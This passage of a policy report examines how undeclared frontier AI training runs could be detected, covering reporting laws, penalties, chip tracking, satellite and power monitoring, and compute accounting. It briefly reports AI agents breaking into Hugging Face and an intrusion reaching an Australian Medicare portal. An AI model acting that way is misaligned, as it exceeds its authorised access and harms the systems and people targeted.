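California's law, SB 53, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach on the assumptions used earlier. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must publish a report when they release a model above the threshold, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These larger developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally,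 normally every three months.

None of these duties applies at the start of training. Someone who starts a run intended to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP immediately counts as a "frontier developer" but doesn't have to tell anybody.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, where the bill is SB 315. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its thresholds match California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

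New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement should mainly contain the company's identity, its contact details and, for some companies, its owners. The regulator would learn from it who trains frontier models in New York, but not when a training run starts or how large it is.

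China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the Chinese public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can ask them about their training data. The rules have no compute threshold and exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public. Chinese officials may well learn more from informal contact with companies than from these filings, but foreign governments cannot check that.

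| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Would anyone notice an unreported run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or knowing that a run will pass it | European Commission | Perhaps after release, but probably not before |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Release, a critical safety incident, or a risk assessment of internal use | Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General can sue | Only through an incident, an insider or the release itself |
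| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus plans to develop or operate a model in the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office may know the company without knowing about the run |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Launching a service that could influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Not through the filings, if the model stays in-house |

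These laws would be even less useful to an agreement with a lower limit. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below both American thresholds, and Scher and colleagues propose a ban starting at a hundredth of California's threshold.

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", because companies design their own safety practices and the government checks what they claim. This is a reasonable way to check whether a declaration is correct, but it does little to establish whether it is complete, since the regulator depends on the developer to reveal that a model exists. California's legislators seem to have seen part of the problem, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly advice on updating the definitions, whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

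### Rich investors, little revenue

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a private group with less than $500 million in revenue does not face them if it fails to report an incident. Such a group could still afford a very large training run if investors gave it enough money. Renting 100,000 H100s for 29 days would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

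Even for large companies, California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. An amendment cut it from $10 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. In the earlier example, a company stood to gain $500 million from an undeclared run. If its only possible loss were a single $1 million fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 99.8% to deter it. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover, which would lower that threshold to 25%. Companies also fear lawsuits and lost customers, so California's fine is not the only deterrent.

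New York's fines are a little higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement. That comes to $365,000 a year, much less than one day's rent on a frontier cluster.

### Enforcement so far

Misbehaving AI systems, not missing declarations, prompted the investigations made public in 2026. In July, many of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer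 protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

These cases show that officials can compel a company to hand over evidence once they know what to ask about. They may learn of a break-in because the victim notices it and complains, but a secret training run harms nobody while it is going on, so nobody outside the company has a reason to report it.

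The US government can also act quickly against a leading developer. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreigner without a licence, and the company shut both models down worldwide. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day. Rasser complains that Washington has no standard process for checking such claims. In this case the government had the power to act but relied on another company for the information.

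### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. Each company would adopt internal controls on its models, appoint a team to check them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results.

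Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments criticizes the companies for declaring only that they "believe" each of them "should" put the controls in place. They use the firmer "will" just once, when they promise to meet regularly.

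According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed on plans to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, so the accord could have some legal force.

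Even if every company that signed the accord complied fully, the government would learn little about training. The auditors would report to the company's own board, and they would assess whether its controls work rather than search for a training run that managers had left out of company records. There is no government-appointed auditor and no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and companies that did not sign have made no commitments under it.

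California may go further. Two laws signed in September regulate who can audit AI companies, though neither makes audits compulsory. A later order by the governor raises the possibility of stationing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A verifier who worked on site and could see how the company allocated its chips would be much more likely to notice an undeclared training run than someone who only read its reports. On 18 November the state also published recommendations for new legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

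Federal legislation is less likely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both parties support mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. But a president who opposes binding AI rules can veto either, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. IFP, an American think tank, suggests measures that rely less on what developers choose to disclose. The Commerce Department would track sales of US chips, and intelligence agencies would develop ways of monitoring AI computing on their own.

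### Three months to tell Australia

A government can learn of an incident involving a company months after it happens. In June 2026, an intrusion involving OpenAI reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. This is only indirect evidence about how companies would report training, because the case concerned an intrusion rather than a training run.

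Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. A legal deadline would not have shortened that part, because California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. An intrusion that injures nobody may not qualify as a "critical safety incident". Neither state's law requires a company to report to a foreign government.

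A developer knows about its own training run from the first day, so an honest company could report it much sooner. A cloud company that has to work out what its tenant is doing is in a position more like OpenAI's in June. If it took three months to find out and tell someone, a month-long run would have ended two months earlier.

### Why a government might keep quiet

Some governments will know about an undeclared training run and protect the company. The company may be their best hope of keeping up with a rival, or it may supply their army. Reporting the run would also mean admitting that the national regulator had failed, and might bring trade restrictions on the country.

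A government can partly separate itself from training by hiring a contractor, especially if the ministry that orders the model forbids the contractor to discuss it. California's law allows for this, since it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity. Before the bill passed, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, so someone who worked on the model for an outside firm could not rely on them.

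A government may also leave something out of a declaration because it doesn't know about it. In a federal country, the officials who receive reports may not be the ones who deal with foreign governments. California can pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, and before doing so it must give serious weight to trade secrets and national security. The US government could therefore file an incomplete declaration in good faith while a state office held a relevant report.

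Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is sheltering a company until they see how the government responds to an alert. A government that stalls, as Iran did when inspectors asked to take samples at the Kalaye workshop, is more likely to be sheltering the company. Any agreement needs short deadlines for responding to alerts, or the company will have time to destroy the evidence.

### When a state answers for a company

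International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Three of them matter here:

- Under Article 5, a state is responsible for a company that exercises governmental authority under its law, as a private prison operator might. Training a model would rarely count.
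- Under Article 8, it is responsible for a company that acts on its instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, it is responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The International Court of Justice has interpreted control narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By the same reasoning, a defence ministry that orders a contractor to carry out a prohibited training run is responsible for it, but a government that only licensed the company, subsidised its electricity or owned some of its shares probably is not.

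A state may still have broken a duty of its own. Many international obligations require *due diligence*, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent harm that the state knows about or should know about. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. It also held that the militants' acts became acts of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation.

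The Commission's articles do not create a duty to look for secret training, so an AI agreement would have to create one. If states promise to take reasonable measures, a government that registered its clusters, checked its cloud companies and was still deceived has complied. If they promise that no prohibited run will take place, the same government has broken the agreement even though the run was not its own act. The first version seems better for dealing with private violations, because a government can report what it finds without admitting a breach of its own. But it needs a list of minimum measures, or a state could call almost any effort reasonable.

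It would be difficult to prove that a government gave instructions, because the evidence would be in its own files. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, the court allowed a state without access to direct proof to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Chip deliveries to a contractor, or an unexplained military exemption for a data centre, might count as evidence of this kind. They would be easier to document than a written order, but a court would still want them to point clearly to one conclusion.

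### Countries that stay outside

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. A company in a country outside the agreement could train a model of any size without breaking international rules, and companies from member states could move their work there or hire local partners. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, warns in a post that even a few researchers who relocated could give such a country a disproportionate boost. Outsiders could also develop better algorithms, which would reduce the number of chips anyone needs.

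The team's main answer is to deny these countries chips. The members would include the states that control chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced machinery, and would refuse to export any of it. They would also monitor their own data centres so that outsiders could not rent chips there. Existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a commentary by researchers who favour a pause, proposes that factories stop making chips suited to training and produce only chips for running approved models. It estimates that going significantly beyond today's frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

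This should work well against a country that wants to build a frontier AI industry from nothing, but not against a company that already has enough chips for a single training run.

Members would keep legal power over their own citizens and companies, which the draft forbids to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. An engineer who went abroad to do such research could face arrest, but members might not find out, because the host country would have no duty to report foreign staff.

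If persuasion and sanctions failed, the draft would let members escalate to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. But a treaty cannot authorise its members to use force against a state that has not joined it. They would need another legal basis, such as a Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Military action is also poorly suited to stopping a private offender. If the government does not know what the company is doing, giving it the evidence and asking it to act would be quicker and much less dangerous.

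Governments can apply gentler pressure by setting conditions on market access, as the EU already does by applying its AI Act to foreign developers that sell in Europe. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join EU members in requiring safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. That could influence American companies even if the United States stayed outside an agreement, but a group that trains a model only for its own use could ignore the requirements.

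## Whether hidden chips and data centres can be found

If nobody reports a training run, the monitoring body has to find the hardware without its owner's help. No government has tried this yet for an AI agreement, but researchers map data centres from satellite images, and investigators trace smuggled chips. Their work gives some idea of what outsiders can find and how late they find it.

### What satellites can see

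Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land. Analysts can count the fans in images with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel or better. They use the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, then its power, and finally its number of chips.

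About 80% of these power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling unit for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

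Epoch AI's map of data centres began with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage of China is weaker, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

The 46% figure does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site, because the owners of the mapped sites were mostly not hiding them. Epoch AI usually starts from an announcement, a news report or a permit. It recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centres there. An owner who wanted secrecy would try to avoid leaving such clues. On the other hand, Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and intelligence agencies have better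 satellites and other sources.

Smaller data centres are harder to find, and Epoch AI expects to miss many below 100 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 100 megawatts would supply about 83,000. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three and a half days and 10²⁶ in five weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* says that outsiders can detect a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a facility would need only about 12 megawatts, so that claim looks optimistic for satellite images alone.

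Infrared images might help because the heat from a large cluster is difficult to mask, according to Wasil and colleagues. They do not say how small a site the method could find. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a known data centre starts operating, which is easier than searching a whole country for an unknown one.

### What electricity records can show

A power meter measures how much energy a site uses, which gives an upper limit on how much computing it could have done. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s would take about 8 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 900 American homes use in a year. The meter would not show what the electricity was used for.

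Scher and Thiergart consider a 6-megawatt site too small to be found by its power use. Such a site draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and they cite an estimate that around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts each. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power when they wrote in 2024. A search for heavy power users would therefore produce many false alarms. The search would also get harder over time, because chips were becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year.

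Wasil and colleagues likewise expect rough energy measurements to catch only large violations. Foreign governments might need espionage to get even those measurements, but a government that suspects a company on its own territory can order the utility to hand over its records. Electricity data are therefore much more useful when a company has deceived its government than when the two are working together.

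### Following chips through customs

Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so they usually cross at least one border before anyone uses them. Customs records give the value, origin and destination of each shipment. They can show that more hardware has entered a country than its known sites would need, but they cannot locate a data centre.

Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. Smuggling could explain the increase, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers had a reason to hurry because new American export rules were about to take effect. That month Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

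Comparing the records of two countries gives a stronger signal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference would buy about 90,000 H100s at Colossus's price. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but trade statistics also disagree when goods pass through a third country or officials classify them differently.

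Finding the individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records from 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million. They travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Their value is less than half of one per cent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures, although the routes and dates differ somewhat from Epoch AI's. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

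Estimates of a country's total computing power are too uncertain to reveal a small theft. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Ten thousand missing chips would be too few to notice within that range. Customs records also help little once chips are in the violator's country, because a domestic resale, such as one between two American companies, crosses no border.

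### What smuggling shows about private intermediaries

Investigators enforcing American export controls have spent several years tracing chips through private companies that want to hide where the chips are going. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

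The estimate combines two calculations. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers that figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The result is about 530,000. The second starts from the Chinese market, where selling such chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker. The result is about 700,000.

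Much depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper limit). It based the estimate of a quarter partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria, writing for ChinaTalk, estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method in its second calculation, so an error in the CNAS model could affect all three.

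Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed most of it on to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many servers. A supplier that compared the orders with the buyer's buildings and power supply might have noticed this before shipping the servers.

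The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found hardware equivalent to about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of comparison to account for uranium. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did. C4ADS describes a network of owners behind the company who may have ties to China, which suggests that even establishing who is responsible for missing chips can take a long time.

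Investigators have had some success catching large intermediaries, whose orders, shipping documents and employees can all give them away. But they often catch them late. One arrest can reveal years of earlier deals, as Epoch AI points out. This improves the count of hidden chips but doesn't recover them. Those enforcing an agreement to limit training would need to know about the chips before the buyer had finished using them.

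Small dealers are harder to follow. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online in 2024, many of them offering a few dozen chips a month. If China joined an agreement and banned unregistered sales, these dealers would presumably stop advertising and become harder to find, but Chinese police would then have a reason to look for them. China has tolerated the smuggling recorded so far, so fewer chips would probably disappear under an agreement that both countries enforced.

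### Intelligence work

Spies, intercepted messages and bank records can reveal what a building is used for, which photographs often cannot. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to combine these sources with satellite and infrared images and information about the chip supply chain. It expects governments to rely heavily on intelligence if they make an agreement before better monitoring technology is ready.

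There is no fixed minimum size for a chip cluster that intelligence agencies can detect. An informant could reveal a cluster of 200 chips, while a well-guarded site with 20,000 might remain secret for years. What agencies find also depends on where they choose to look, and they have more reason to watch a rival's military laboratories than an obscure company in a friendly country.

Financial records are one way to look for private groups. Banks already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Banks would then flag many legitimate start-ups, and would probably miss chips bought outside the banking system. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators to follow.

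Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but it was not. An AI agreement would need a way to check a tip without revealing the source, ideally by letting inspectors visit the suspected building soon afterwards.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip register stays accurate only if someone checks that the chips are still where their owners registered them.

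Inspectors can already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Visits are reliable but expensive, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends them mainly for high-risk sales. An auditor could instead direct an employee through the building by video, although the company might stage the tour or fake the footage with AI.

Timing signals are a cheaper way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a digital signature that only its secret key can produce. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied the key to another machine, which is why Scher and Thiergart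 think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) says the method is accurate to a few hundred miles, so chips near a border could cause false alarms. Chips that are broken, in storage or disconnected could also cause them. If a register covered 10 million chips and 1% were offline on a given day, inspectors would have to account for 100,000 offline chips. They could still use the signals to decide where to look first, as Tang and Tran intend.

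The rough accuracy of location checks is a more serious weakness for detecting private violations. The checks might show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is now in China, but not that an American company has moved 2,000 chips from a registered data centre in Ohio to an unregistered warehouse 50 miles away. Inspectors would have to notice that change by counting chips.

By February 2026 Nvidia had developed software that could show which country a chip was operating in, but it appeared to work only on the Blackwell generation, so older chips, including the H100, would need another method. Nvidia stressed that the software could not disable a chip.

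American law has moved towards checking chips after they are sold, though mostly through paperwork. For example, the January 2026 policy for selling certain Nvidia chips to China made sellers identify remote users as well as buyers. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can check this information once the chips are in China.

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, within about a year exporters could adopt timing checks voluntarily, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, could make them a condition of export. In July 2026 BIS still had a small budget and outdated technology. The administration had requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which the report considers insufficient. Independent auditors could do some of the work, but the government had no system for accrediting them.

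### What an untracked share could train

Converting an untracked share into a number of chips requires knowing the size of the world's stock. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a figure repeated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). Sales have grown quickly since.

Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That was about 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, so all the companies counted sold about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, buyers would have acquired roughly another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026. The example below rounds the resulting stock to 40 million.

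The time needed for a training run is:

time = compute ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Suppose that 1% of the stock is untracked. That is 400,000 H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, they perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second:

10²⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰) = 62,500 seconds ≈ 17 hours

| Untracked share | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
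| 3% | 1.2 million | 6 hours | 2.4 days |
| 1.5% | 600,000 | 12 hours | 5 days |
| 1% | 400,000 | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 10 weeks | 2 years |

The second row shows the 1.5% of chips that would be untracked if governments met Plan A's target of tracking 98.5%. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the times.

These times assume that one actor controls all the untracked chips and has connected them. If 4,000 owners had 100 each, no single owner could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than about eight years. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from a coverage figure alone whether the untracked 1% is one serious violation or many small ones. They also need to know the largest number of chips that any one actor could have gathered.

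One Chinese dealer in smuggled chips told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A buyer would need more than two and a half years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP of training with 300 H100s, or just under five months with 2,000. A buyer could place several orders, and the biggest alleged smuggling schemes moved far more chips, though brokers may have divided them among many customers.

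### Who leaves a trail

A company that builds its own cluster of 10,000 H100s has to buy about $350 million worth of chips and find 12 megawatts of power. In the United States, it would normally need an air-quality permit for its backup generators. Builders, chip suppliers, the utility and the site's staff would all know about the site. Epoch AI has six separate sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. A company trying to hide a cluster would leave less evidence, but it would struggle to remove it all, and a government that becomes suspicious can demand the records.

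Large companies do have an advantage because they already own so many chips that a delivery of 10,000 more attracts little attention, and they can put the new ones in a data centre that everyone knows about. Satellites and customs records would then show nothing unusual.

How easily a contractor's chips can be found depends on where they are. A defence ministry can put its contractor's chips on a military site, keep the permits secret and refuse inspections. Barnett expects some governments to resist tracking there, so foreign intelligence might be the only way to learn what the contractor was doing. A contractor that rents chips in a commercial data centre has no building of its own to find, but the cloud company has the contractor's payment records and usually some proof of its identity.

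A small group leaves much less evidence. Three hundred H100s draw about as much power as 330 American homes, too little to stand out in satellite images or grid data. C4ADS traced purchases totalling just 56 chips by Chinese universities and research institutes, but it found them in government records, which a criminal network would not file. However, a cluster small enough to escape notice would take years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

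Clusters of 1,000 to 5,000 chips are probably the most difficult for a monitor. Five thousand H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months, and 1,000 would take nine and a half months. Sites of this size need no more than 6 megawatts, so satellites and power data are unlikely to expose them. But the chips would cost $35 million to $175 million, and few private groups could buy that many without a supplier noticing. A register that made suppliers report such orders, including resales, would give inspectors a better chance of finding the group than searching for its building would.

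## Whether undeclared training inside known data centres can be seen

A company with 100,000 registered chips can secretly train a model on chips that inspectors have already counted, then report the work as something else or not report it. A contractor can do the same on a ministry's chips, and a tenant can do it on rented ones. Counting chips won't reveal this training, so inspectors need a record of what the chips did.

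### Adding up a month of computing

Compute accounting treats a data centre's computing time much as nuclear inspectors treat a plant's uranium. Baker and colleagues describe several versions, and the simplest comes down to four steps:

1. Inspectors work out the site's capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they were running, which electricity meters on the servers can confirm.
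2. The company declares its jobs and the number of operations in each, and inspectors convert these into chip-hours.
3. Inspectors pick parts of those jobs at random and run them again on computers they trust, to check that the company really did the work.
4. They subtract the declared jobs from the capacity. Whatever is left over is unexplained.

The conversion in the second step is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × fraction of the peak achieved)

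At its peak an H100 performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so at 40% of the peak it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸. The accounts of an imaginary site might look like this:

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 H100s for 30 days) | 72.0 |
| Declared training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 41.7 |
| Answering customers' requests | 25.0 |
| Idle time and repairs | 3.9 |
| Unexplained | 1.4 |

The unexplained part is about 2% of the site's capacity, equal to 2,000 chips running all month. If the gap stayed that size for a year and somebody was using all of it for training, the result would be:

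2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is two and a half times the European Union's threshold and 25 times the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

An error of 2% would be a good result. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed of the run varied by 1–2% with the time of day alone. The fraction of peak speed achieved is a much bigger source of error, because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose the company in the example claims to have reached 40% but actually reached 50%. Its declared run then took 33.3 million chip-hours instead of 41.7 million. It could have used the other 8.3 million to do another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a single month, and the accounts would look the same.

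To address this, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume that every company runs its chips efficiently, so that no company could gain by understating its efficiency. But if inspectors assume 50% and an honest company manages only 40%, more than 8 million legitimate chip-hours will seem to be missing. Inspectors might have to help such companies improve their software, perhaps with compensation. Other versions of compute accounting estimate the work from power use, or check whether power use over time fits the declared job. These could narrow the error but have their own difficulties.

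Some customers also use AI chips for other work, such as scientific simulations. Inspectors could ask them to move this work to ordinary processors, or could examine the code. The largest false claims would be easier to spot because they would be implausible. For example, inspectors would have reason to question a leading AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion on weather simulations.

### How many jobs to run again

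Sample re-runs are for catching false labels, for instance when a company records secret training as customer requests. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives these results:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
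|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site. If 2% of the records were false, as might happen if 2,000 of 100,000 chips were doing secret work, about 150 checks would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. Inspectors could therefore check a huge data centre with a small set of computers. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record and that the company recorded the job. If it did not, inspectors cannot sample the job and have to rely on the gap in the accounts.

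Re-running a job is also difficult because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the same calculation can give slightly different answers if the chips do the additions in a different order. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce a result exactly if the company logs a few details, such as its software versions and how many requests it processed together. A dishonest company could also prepare data or code to fool the test, and researchers have proposed only partial defences against this.

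Even a genuine mismatch could be due to a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspectors' software. If one honest record in 10,000 failed for such reasons, and inspectors checked 1,000 records a day at each site, each site would produce a false alarm every ten days on average. The parties would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

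### Chips, cables and sensors

The company owns the machines that produce these records, so inspectors need evidence that the company can't easily falsify. Baker and colleagues consider three separate sets of technical methods, each of which could support a complete system of checks.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip would start only with approved software, which would keep a signed record of the code and data the chip used. This gives the closest view of the work, since the other two layers rely on inference from outside. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests. But these features have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Some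 hardware flaws can be fixed only by replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

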